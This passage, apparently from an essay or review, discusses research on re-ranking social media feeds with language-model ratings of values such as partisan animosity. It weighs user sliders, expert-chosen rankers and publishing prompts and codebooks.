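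This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from model ratings, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say may overrepresent Western values. People may also post more about pleasure than about tolerance, in which case a feed in random order would show a similar imbalance. To find out how much the ranking contributes, researchers would have to compare the posts it selected with the ones it left out.

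The reply still refutes the idea that a platform stays neutral by leaving its engagement ranking alone, but it doesn't justify any particular replacement. Engagement ranking may promote contempt as a by-product, but a feed that demotes opposition to bipartisanship takes a side on a question that voters legitimately disagree about. Republicans' and Democrats' feeds contain different shares of AAPA posts, so that choice would look partisan even if the ratings were correct. Chronological order avoids rating posts, but it favours whoever posts most often.

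One answer is to let users decide, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did. Their participants' slider settings mostly matched the values they had reported in a questionnaire, though loosely (an average correlation of .39). Personal control works well for goals that mainly concern the user, such as seeing more posts about learning, but less well for animosity, because people who enjoy contempt for the other party are unlikely to turn it down, and it also affects others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one user can move a value away from what the rest of the population chooses, so that nobody could filter out opposing values completely, though somebody would have to set those limits.

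Experts could choose instead. Stray and colleagues held an open competition in which judges from several academic fields helped select three of the five ranking systems. The research team picked the other two, both of which used classifiers from Jigsaw, which also helped pay for testing them. Stray and colleagues disclose this, but a platform that made similar choices in private might not. Jia and colleagues recommend that companies also consult policymakers and the communities that a ranking affects, particularly marginalised ones, whose language a model may misinterpret.

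If a platform published its codebook and prompt, a user whose post dropped 400 places in the ranking could see which rule was applied and dispute the rule or the rating. Hostile authors could also see which words to avoid, so the platform would need fresh human ratings more often.
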